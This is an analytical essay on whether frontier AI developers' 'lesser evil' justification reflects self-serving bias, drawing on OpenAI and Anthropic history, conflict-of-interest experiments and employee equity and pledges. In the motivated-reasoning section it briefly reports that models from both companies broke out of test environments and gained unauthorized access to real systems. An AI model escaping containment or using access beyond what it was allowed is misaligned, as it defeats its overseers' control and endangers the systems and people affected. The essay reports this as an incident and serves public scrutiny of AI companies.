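# Self-serving bias in AI developers' belief that they are the lesser evil

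## The claim to be the lesser evil, and the terms needed to examine it

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say the technology could be catastrophic for humanity. They usually justify building it with a lesser-evil claim, which is that someone will build it regardless and the world is safer if their organization helps build it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both argued this way, and the public record is fullest for those two. Other frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models of their time) include Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

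The lesser-evil claim is a very convenient belief for anyone who works at a company that makes it. It lets them do fascinating, prestigious and well-paid work while thinking of themselves as protecting everybody else. People tend to drift toward convenient beliefs, usually without noticing, so developers might believe the claim even if it were false. But its convenience doesn't make it false, just as a surgeon who earns a fee for every operation can still be right that a patient needs one.

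No published experiment has measured this bias in the staff of a frontier developer. Existing experiments tested other people in other situations, so their results may not apply to AI companies.

### Three claims in one

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to shape its models' character, call the company's position a "calculated bet." Given that powerful AI is on its way whatever Anthropic does, they write, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier, because the alternative is to leave it to others who focus on safety less. That packs together three claims:

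1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
3. Our taking part reduces the risk by more than it adds by speeding up the race.

Any of these can be false while the other two are true.

The claim to be the lesser evil depends on AI development being inevitable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes as Anthropic's chief executive that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable." If a pause is infeasible, one company's staying out won't prevent much. If a pause is undesirable, it would be right to build AI even if everyone could agree to stop. Amodei has other reasons for this second claim: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build AI safely (he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise). If a pause turns out to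 be possible, his lesser-evil argument fails, but these other reasons remain. The appeal to inevitability is also somewhat circular, since a company that joins a race because it expects one gives everyone else another reason to expect it. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, goes further and traces the AI labs' inability to stop to the way each of them began.

A company can be more careful than its rivals and still be fairly reckless. Being more careful also doesn't guarantee that its entry makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe without company A is 20%. A joins, and has a 30% chance of being the first to reach the decisive systems. If A gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. But A's entry has made everyone hurry, so if a rival gets there first, the chance is now 23%. The total is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 23% = 20.6%,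 so A has made the world slightly more dangerous despite being much more careful than its rivals. If the rivals copy some of A's precautions and their figure falls to 18%, the total becomes 17.1%, and A was right to join. The answer depends mostly on how A's presence affects its rivals, which nobody can observe directly because nobody can see what would have happened if A had stayed out.

Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argued that safety researchers need frontier models, since some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It also said that research motivated by safety could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. As precautions, the company said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable and had held back the first version of Claude, trained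 in spring 2022, until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

By 2026 Amodei was basing the argument on a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top," in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and then lets something like market forces push its rivals to match them. He explicitly distinguishes this from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He argues that other developers can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that responsible practices attract talent, and that public analyses of risk improve society's oversight. His most concrete example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

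Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic's track record validates the approach overall. That may be so, but he is judging a company he founded, and the recruitment story doesn't show what the rivals went on to do, or would have done without prompting. Others reach the opposite verdict from the same record. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Adler says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

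### Each founder's more dangerous rival

The lesser-evil claim is older than Anthropic. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." In that case, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own posts. A month later Altman proposed that safety be a "first-class requirement" of the lab that became OpenAI. In December the founders drafted an announcement that described OpenAI as a nonprofit that could concentrate on benefiting humanity because it had no financial obligations.

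The private messages around the launch have the same moral tone. Musk told the new team that their competitors outgunned them by a ridiculous margin, "but we have right on our side." Two months later he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

Musk told much the same story in court in April 2026, testifying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist," someone who favors humans over digital life-forms (Fortune, 2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), evidence in the case indicated that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than Google and Facebook. OpenAI's lawyer instead told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about beating Google. Musk was by then running a competitor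 of OpenAI, and OpenAI was defending itself, so both sides had a stake in their accounts. The 2015 emails are better evidence because they were written before the two men fell out.

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that there were good arguments that the plan to open-source AI was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. This directly challenged the third part of the claim. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup." Sutskever's reply addressed the objection and also let them continue as planned.

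In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left primarily because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part.

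In April 2023, Musk told Fox News that an AI that seeks the truth might be the best path to safety, and later that year he launched xAI to compete with OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, promising to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Both statements clearly implied a comparison with OpenAI.

Not every developer has claimed to be the lesser evil. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical," and Page, according to Musk, expected utopia. People who think the technology is safe don't need that claim, but they may still be biased, since believing that AI is harmless is also comfortable for someone who sells it.

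OpenAI could have been more careful than Google in 2015, and Anthropic more careful than OpenAI in 2021, so both companies could have been right when they were founded. But all three are still developing AI, and at most one developer can be the most careful. If the leaders of several companies each sincerely believe that theirs is, all but one of them must be wrong. Several developers could truthfully make the weaker claim that they are better than the worst of their rivals, but a developer that claims only this has to explain why the world needs it at the frontier when a more careful company is already there.

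### Bias, lying and honest error

A *self-serving bias* is a systematic error in judgment that favors the judge's own interests or self-image. *AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020), a paper on why ethics principles do so little to change what AI practitioners do, describes a simple demonstration. When people rate how ethical they are relative to others on a scale from 0 to 100, most choose a number above 50. When they rate their organization against other organizations, the average is also above 50, though it should be exactly 50. These results show that the group is wrong but not which members are, because some people who rate themselves highly really do behave better than most. The same problem arises with the AI companies, though there are far fewer of them.

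*Motivated reasoning* can lead to such an error. It means weighing evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An employee of either company who took the rival's incident as proof of recklessness and her own employer's as a lesson learned would be engaging in motivated reasoning, unless she knew of some relevant difference between the two incidents.

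A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which someone who ought to judge impartially gains from one of the answers, even if their judgment is perfect. In June 2015, Altman suggested giving OpenAI's researchers a financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build," in the form of YC equity (shares), to remove some of the conflict. Anthropic has tied financial gain more closely to what it builds. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success is central to the company's mission because it pays for frontier research and brings influence over policy and industry norms. That reasoning may be sound, but it also means that a decision in favor of revenue can nearly always pass as a decision in favor of safety.

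*Bounded ethicality* is the finding that people act against their own ethical standards without realizing it. In Hagendorff's account, people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and use reasoning afterward to justify them. A founder's evident sincerity is therefore weak evidence that their belief in being the lesser evil is unbiased.

Private records, such as emails or the diary of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, can help to rule out lying, because they can show whether people sincerely believe what they say in public. Altman's 2015 email counts in his favor, since he was making the lesser-evil argument in private before OpenAI existed. This evidence is limited, though, because he was writing to a rich potential backer who was afraid of Google.

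Honest error is harder to tell from bias. Nobody knows how to forecast the effects of a new AI company, so even intelligent people with nothing at stake will make mistakes. But honest mistakes should go in both directions, with some staff wrongly concluding that their own employer is the reckless one. Biased mistakes favor the interests of the person making them and shift when those interests change. The most telling evidence would therefore come from comparing people who have the same information but different stakes, or one person's views before and after a change of employer.

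Even that evidence is inconclusive, because people who already think Anthropic is the careful company are more likely to apply there. Its staff would rate it above OpenAI whether or not working there had biased their judgment. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to roles at random, but nobody assigns researchers to AI companies that way.

In 2023, after setting out its expectation of rapid AI progress, Anthropic wrote that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development." The remark was about the forecast, which supports the belief that someone will build the technology anyway. It did not address the more flattering judgment that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

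### What the staff think

A first step in testing for this bias would be to ask employees of every frontier developer to rate all the companies on safety, including their own. No published survey has done this. The survey that comes closest in whom it covers is an anonymous one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, designed it with Coventry University. The questions are about how people raise concerns and what stops them, and AIWI tells participants, "We do not compare or rank companies." That promise is a sensible way to encourage nervous employees to answer honestly, but it means the survey can't show how they rate their own company against the others.

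Other surveys are less relevant. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports the views of 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what labs should do, but not on how well their own employers meet those standards. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) breaks down its results by employer, with 67 respondents from Google DeepMind, 42 from Google and 30 from Apple, but it covers people's experience at work. DeepMind's staff gave slightly fewer unfavorable answers than other respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

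Employees' behavior suggests that they don't simply adopt their employer's view. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, reported that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned with the side of Anthropic, a direct competitor. But someone could prefer Anthropic's politics and still think OpenAI is the safer developer.

Jacob Coxon is closer to the ideal witness because he spent three years doing research at both companies. Huamani reported that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Loyalty to either employer can't explain Coxon's view, but neither people who resign in alarm nor people who stay are a random sample of employees.

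## How a conflict of interest produces a sincere belief

For decades, psychologists have run laboratory experiments that randomly give people a small stake in some answer and then measure what they believe. The results point to a fairly ordinary process. People know which answer would suit them, and the evidence is ambiguous enough to support several. They scrutinize evidence they dislike more closely than evidence they like. They feel impartial because they did look at the evidence, and they believe what they say.

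### Building a case for the answer one wants

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed earlier experiments and argued that people who want a particular answer still reason, but with different facts and rules from people who only want to be right. They use the rules most likely to produce the answer they want, rather than the ones that seem most appropriate. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may even work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. People who reason this way don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity," a phrase she took from two other psychologists.

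In Kunda's account, this bias is limited because people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they accept the answer they didn't want. The bias therefore depends heavily on ambiguity. An Anthropic employee would struggle to persuade herself that Claude has no competitors. She could much more easily believe that Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful, which nobody can check directly. If Kunda is right, bias should show up most in the judgment that a company's participation reduces risk on balance, and least in matters anyone can look up, such as whether the company published a safety report before releasing a model.

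*Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of this uneven scrutiny. People ask "Can I believe it?" about claims they want to believe and "Must I believe it?" about claims they don't. Nearly any study is enough for a yes to the first question, but hardly any is enough for a yes to the second.

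The best-known demonstration is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which Kunda describes. They recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty and gave each person two studies, one with evidence that executions deter crime and one with evidence that they don't. Both sides were more critical of the methods in the study they disagreed with. They made reasonable criticisms, such as small samples or missing controls (the experimenters had supplied a list of possible criticisms), but which study they criticized depended on its conclusion. By the end the two sides were further apart than before, although everybody had read the same mixed evidence. Earlier, however, after reading a single study and before seeing any criticisms, people on both sides had moved toward its conclusion. An engineer at xAI who read one report that ranked her company first on safety and another that ranked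 it last would probably worry about the sample size only in the second.

There is an innocent explanation for results like these, and Kunda takes it seriously. Someone who already has good reason to think executions deter crime can reasonably doubt a study that finds they don't. Likewise, a Google DeepMind researcher who has sat through years of her company's safety reviews knows things that the writer of a hostile report doesn't.

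To separate the effect of what people want to believe from what they already believe, Kunda gave men and women an article about the dangers of caffeine for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine. So the doubters were the people with something to lose if the article was right. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Kunda couldn't assign caffeine habits at random, but prior beliefs alone don't easily explain the result. In a later experiment with B. R. Sherman, readers who got unwelcome news about caffeine listed fewer strengths in the study's methods, even without a list of criticisms to help them. They still recognized that some parts of the study were stronger than others, but they rated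 all of them lower.

Wanting an answer can also make people reason better. People estimating the chance that a particular car was green usually make the mistake of ignoring how common green cars are. When experimenters asked them to answer as the green car company's lawyer, they took this into account. An employee with a strong motive to defend her company may therefore find a good argument that nobody else had looked for, and critics would have to answer it despite her motive.

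### Knowing the commission before weighing the evidence

If bias enters while people are weighing the evidence, those who know beforehand what they stand to gain should be more biased than those who find out afterwards. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested this with advisors who recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their choice. Advisors who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. Learning about it first also affected what they believed about the investments, which suggests that they had partly convinced themselves. The bias disappeared when the experimenters removed every possible justification for the self-serving recommendation, but even a minimal justification was enough to sustain it, which is roughly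 what Kunda's account implies.

*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) repeated the timing test with a task in which the right advice could be calculated. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2, and otherwise paid nothing. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or a bad version, with a 40% chance. The advisor saw one random draw from B. A draw of $2 raises the probability that B is the good version from one half to two thirds, which makes B worth $1.33 on average, compared with $1.20 for A. A draw of $0 lowers that probability to one quarter and makes B worth $1.00. An honest advisor would therefore recommend B after a $2 draw and A after a $0 draw. Each advisor earned 15 cents for recommending one particular product, and for 213 of the 299 advisors that product was the wrong one for the client.

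Among those 213, 79% of the advisors who saw the commission before the draw recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. When the commission and the client's interest favored the same product, the order made no significant difference.

Of the advisors who assessed the draw before they knew what they stood to gain, 62% still took the money. Many of them had presumably just decided that they would rather have the 15 cents. Only the 17-percentage-point gap depended on the order of the information, so only that gap is good evidence of self-deception.

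Advisors' beliefs shifted too. They updated less after a draw that went against their commission than after one that favored it, as if they had paid less attention to the bad news. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found only weak evidence that this difference was larger among advisors who had chosen to see the commission first. In related experiments, multiplying the stakes by ten and by a hundred didn't significantly change the effect of the order.

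They also let thousands of other advisors choose whether to see the commission or the evidence first. When the choice was free, 55% of a general online sample chose the commission first, as did 45% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When seeing the commission first cost a third of it, 41% of the online sample still chose to. In a separate group, 30% paid the same price to see the evidence first, apparently to keep themselves honest. One participant wanted to know the commission in advance to be "less tempted by the randomized drawing of product B."

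That counts against the idea that people drift into bias without noticing. Some people evidently have a rough idea of how they will fool themselves, and arrange to do it.

Like the advisor who sees the commission first, staff at AI companies almost always know who employs them when they read about the latest incident. A view they formed before they considered working for a lab is less suspect, but they still read all the later evidence as employees.

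### Private estimates, with money for accuracy

People who give biased advice might privately hold more accurate beliefs. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports one experiment with professional auditors and two that paid people for accurate private estimates.

The auditors were 139 employees of one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's proposed accounts complied with them. Half were told to imagine that they were the company's external auditor, and the others that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in the company. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap that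 large would arise by chance a little under 4% of the time.

The circumstances probably made bias harder to find. The auditors had no real client to please, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias." They had also all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, a rival firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice (which the Supreme Court later overturned), so they had good reason to be careful. However, nine of the 139 asked the researchers to leave out their answers, and the result was so close to the usual 5% cutoff that including them could have changed which side of the cutoff it fell on.

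The auditors also worked out what they thought the right accounting would be. Moore and colleagues report an F of 4.07 and a p of .081 for the difference between the two groups, but at least one of these figures is wrong, because an F of 4.07 in a sample of that size gives a p of about .046. The group averages and their spread give a p of roughly .07 if the two groups were equal in size. So the researchers were probably right to call the difference not significant, which leaves the approvals as the only clear evidence from the auditors.

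For the next experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh and put them in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same material about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their side on the company's value, then wrote an estimate that only the experimenter would see. The researchers told the agents to be as impartial as possible and paid them an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of the figure that eight professors of accounting and finance had settled on, which was $14 million.

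An agent who had only been pretending for the client's benefit now had a good reason to stop. But the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, while the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9, some got a payment that rose with their client's success, and some could win future business worth up to $10 from the client. The type of pay did not significantly affect the agents' private estimates, and even those on the flat fee leaned toward their own side. This suggests that people can become biased without any financial reason to be, but it doesn't show that money has no effect. Each of the six combinations of role and pay had only about nine agents, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the sums were tiny.

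The last experiment, with another 112 people, tested the effect of personal ties. Every agent got a flat $9. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client and only exchanged paperwork, and some first chatted with the client for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave much higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, and the closeness of the relationship made no significant difference. Agents who never met their client favored the client's side by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the gap could easily be chance (p = .11). Group ties can also counteract bias, as loyalty to fellow auditors did in an experiment by the accounting researcher Ronald King.

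In both E-Settle experiments, the researchers asked the agents how far their role had shifted their private estimate. The table compares the agents' answers with the distance between their average estimate and the professors' $14 million.

| Agents | Average private estimate | Distance from $14 million | Shift the agents admitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, pay experiment | $17.6 million | +$3.6 million | +$0.89 million |
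| Buyers' agents, pay experiment | $9.8 million | −$4.2 million | −$0.13 million |
| Sellers' agents, personal ties experiment | $16.5 million | +$2.5 million | +$1.14 million |
| Buyers' agents, personal ties experiment | $11.3 million | −$2.7 million | −$0.61 million |

(For the sellers' agents in the pay experiment, Moore and colleagues give the distance as $2.9 million in their text, which doesn't fit the average they report.)

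The agents knew they were biased. In the pay experiment they rated their own bias at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But they greatly underestimated it, and they had little idea how accurate they were. In the personal ties experiment, 57% of them bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right. An admission of possible bias, like the one Anthropic made in 2023 about its forecasts, therefore doesn't mean that anyone has corrected for it.

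The E-Settle agents may have been unable to undo the bias partly because they were asked to be impartial only after they had read everything as partisans. Kunda describes experiments in which people judged more carefully if they were told, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their views to others. Telling them afterwards had no effect.

The buyers' agents were at least as biased as the sellers' agents, in the opposite direction. The same applies to critics of AI companies. Someone whose job is to warn people about OpenAI, or who publicly quit a lab over safety, has also taken a side before anyone asks them for a neutral opinion, even if they have no financial stake.

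### Litigants who pay for their own bias

The agents in those experiments may not have cared much about a $3 bonus, but people in a series of court-case experiments had more to lose by being biased. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) put 98 business students into 49 pairs, each with a plaintiff and a defendant. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000 over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, and each knew that the other had read them.

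Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, with a reward for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560. The students then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. The outcome counted toward their grades in a negotiation class.

In the 26 pairs that negotiated without any special instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and about 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Across all 49 pairs, the average gap between guesses was $41,800 in the pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 in the pairs that settled. If the students had only been posturing, they would have had good reason to guess honestly in private and then settle quickly. Instead they ran up fees waiting for a judge they thought would take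 their side.

The other 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case first, and most of the gap disappeared. So the students already had the unwelcome facts in the file and had apparently given them too little weight. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reach the same conclusion in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of these experiments, where they attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also found the bias in a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

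Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience with lawsuits would reduce the bias much, although the students they studied might be unusually naive. A litigant would have to lose in court many times before blaming their own judgment instead of the judge's. AI developers get even less feedback, since no judge rules on whether the world would have been safer without their company.

### Why bias is easier to see in other people

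The same research group also tried telling disputants about the bias, but this changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. According to Babcock and colleagues, the disputants came to expect bias from their opponents but seemed to think they themselves were immune. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named this tendency the bias blind spot.

In *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji report a similar result from five studies by Armor. About 85% of the participants considered themselves more objective than their average peer, and they still did after learning about this illusion.

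Chugh and colleagues attribute the blind spot to how people see themselves. Most people think they are moral, competent and deserving, so they assume that they would resist temptation, that they would judge correctly anyway, and that they have earned whatever they gain. Anyone who believes all this will see no conflict of interest to worry about, though they may immediately spot the same conflict in a colleague. As a result, the people most confident of their integrity see the least reason to take precautions.

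People can most easily keep a flattering view of themselves when nobody can check it. Chugh and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their general concern for the environment but judged more realistically how much they recycled. People also rarely find out how honest they are compared with others. The belief that one's company cares more about safety than its rivals do is hard to check, much like general concern for the environment.

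Professionals often cite their professionalism as a safeguard against conflicts of interest. In 2000, Joseph Berardino of Arthur Andersen testified to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that auditors' professionalism and objectivity solved the problem of independence. According to Chugh and colleagues, the commissioners seemed persuaded and didn't do enough. Andersen collapsed two years later, and some of its former auditors completed questionnaires about bias while working at a competitor.

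Moore and Loewenstein offer a different explanation for why people can't find the bias by looking inward. They argue that self-interest often works automatically, a bit like vision, which takes no effort and can't be observed as it happens. Professional duty usually takes deliberate thought, which is slower and easier to observe. Someone who examines their own reasoning will mostly find the deliberate part, with its respectable arguments, and miss the self-interest that biased it.

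As part of their evidence, Moore and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which people remembering a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering two digits, presumably because they had less attention left to resist it. Choosing food is quite different from setting corporate strategy, and Moore and Loewenstein don't think their account fits every conflict of interest. But if it fits even some, an employee who examines her own motives and finds no bias has learned very little about whether she is biased.

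### How reliable the research is

Behavioral ethics, the study of why people break their own moral standards, has had a serious problem with fabricated data. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a well-known 2012 paper on whether people are more honest when they sign a form at the top, after outside researchers showed that one of its experiments used fabricated data. In 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct. She denies it. Max Bazerman, who co-wrote the auditor study and the chapter on bounded ethicality, also co-wrote the 2012 paper. Nobody has accused him of fabricating data, and the retraction didn't involve either the auditor study or the chapter.

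The finding that a partisan role distorts private judgment has held up best. It appeared in both E-Settle experiments and repeatedly in the court case, where plaintiffs in earlier rounds predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. The tasks and participants differed, and every task rewarded accuracy. However, the research teams knew one another well and some had worked together, so these results are weaker evidence than a replication by a skeptical outsider would be.

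The timing effect has also appeared more than once. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, who had worked on the original experiments, found it again with a new task and registered their plans for the online experiments in advance. They also cite a 1995 court-case experiment as earlier evidence that the order of information matters. Only Gneezy and colleagues found that removing every justification eliminates the bias, although this finding bears most directly on a claim as hard to check as the lesser-evil claim.

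Many researchers have found that people judge unwelcome studies more harshly, but they have disagreed about whether desire or prior belief is responsible. Kunda concedes that most of the experiments can't settle this, but the few researchers who tried to rule out prior beliefs as the cause got similar results to the rest.

Bounded ethicality has weaker support as a theory of the unconscious mind. Chugh and colleagues wrote a conceptual chapter and didn't test the theory themselves. They drew partly on research into priming, in which subtle cues supposedly steer people's behavior, and on the Implicit Association Test, which infers hidden attitudes from reaction times. Several famous priming experiments later failed to replicate, and psychologists still argue about how well the test predicts behavior. The finding that people underestimate their own bias doesn't depend on this research, because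 the E-Settle agents showed it directly. But the problems with the research make it less certain that the process is wholly unconscious, as do the advisors who gave up a third of their commission to see it first.

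## Equity, pay and pledged donations in AI companies

Many of the people in those experiments favored one side for a few dollars or less. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, so an employee who concludes that her company should stop could lose most of her savings if it did. Bigger stakes don't necessarily cause proportionally bigger bias. Multiplying the stakes by a hundred made no significant difference in one series of commission experiments, but nobody has tested stakes of several million dollars.

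### What a pause would cost an employee

Anthropic disclosed its founders' holdings in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used those figures to calculate that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At the November 2026 initial public offering price of $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion.

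Estimates for ordinary employees are much rougher. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of the staff have pledged some of their shares to charity, and cites a TechCrunch estimate that these pledges total about $23 billion. Nolan puts the headcount at more than 5,000. If everyone who pledged still works there, the average pledge is around $9 million. Most employees have probably pledged much less, since people who joined in the first year or two usually hold far more shares than recent hires.

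An employee with 50,000 shares would have held $4.15 million of stock at Anthropic's IPO price. If Anthropic decided that its next model was too dangerous to train, announced a pause, and saw its share price halve, she would lose about $2.1 million. The employee and the size of the fall are invented, but a pause would probably lower the price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless Anthropic's AI can help build its own successors. Even without a pause, the price fell 8.5% on the second day of trading, which would have cost her $413,000.

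For now she can't do much to reduce this risk. Most holders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

Owning shares doesn't always work against safety, because it also gives staff a reason to prevent accidents that customers and courts would punish. If an Anthropic model helped criminals shut down a hospital, for example, shareholders would lose money too. Equity is less useful against very large risks. An employee with shares would die like everyone else in a global catastrophe, but if Anthropic paused and the danger turned out to be imaginary, she and the other shareholders would bear much of the cost.

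The same pause would cost people at other companies different amounts. Google DeepMind's staff can hold shares in Alphabet, and Meta's staff in Meta, but both companies make most of their money from advertising. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. OpenAI's staff are about as exposed as Anthropic's, although their shares have no public price yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI's IPO in 2027. If equity were the main source of the lesser-evil claim, people at OpenAI and Anthropic should believe it more firmly than people at DeepMind, but nobody has published the data to check this.

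### Giving the money away

Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged a lot of their equity to charity. The pledges reduce what they personally stand to lose from a pause, but don't remove their stake in the share price and can even increase that stake.

The reason is that the company matches donated shares. In a 2025 online discussion, an employee described the terms: relatively early staff get a 3-to-1 match on up to half of their equity, and later staff get a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. If the employee with 50,000 shares qualifies for the better match and pledges half of them, the company adds 75,000 shares to her 25,000.

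| Shares | Value at $83 | Value if the price halves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge: 50,000 of her own | $4.15 million | $2.08 million | $2.08 million |
| After the pledge: 25,000 she keeps | $2.08 million | $1.04 million | $1.04 million |
| After the pledge: 100,000 for charity | $8.30 million | $4.15 million | $4.15 million |

She now stands to lose half as much herself, but the money she cares about that depends on the share price has grown from 50,000 shares' worth to 125,000. If she values a dollar for her charities at more than 25 cents of her own, the pledge has given her a stronger reason to want a high share price. If she also gives away her remaining shares, without a match, she will have no money of her own at stake, but a halved price would still cost her charities about $5.2 million.

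An AI company employee who has pledged to donate her equity has a decent reason to care about the share price. If she plans to buy malaria nets, a lower price means fewer nets and more dead children, which might trouble her more than having to buy a smaller house. She might also find this bias harder to recognize. Someone who notices that she wants to get rich knows to be a little suspicious of her own reasoning, but wanting to save children doesn't prompt the same suspicion.

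People who sell their shares no longer have a stake in the share price. A charity that has already sold the shares it was given no longer needs Anthropic to do well, although it may be hoping for another gift.

The company's own charitable fund depends on growth even more heavily. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund and said its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Canelakes cites a report that this baseline is the IPO price. If so, the board could make the first addition at $124.50 a share. The fund could then own 7% of a company worth 50% more, which would raise the fund's value from about $70 billion to about $148 billion. Anyone who expects the fund to do good has a charitable reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly.

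The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion in total at the IPO price. Dario Amodei would still have about 48 million shares, worth roughly $4 billion, so a halved price would cost him $2 billion even after he had kept his promise. He also might not keep it, since the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Nor would giving the shares away necessarily cost the founders their influence. Together they control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how that share votes. (The trustees who can appoint most of the board are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.)

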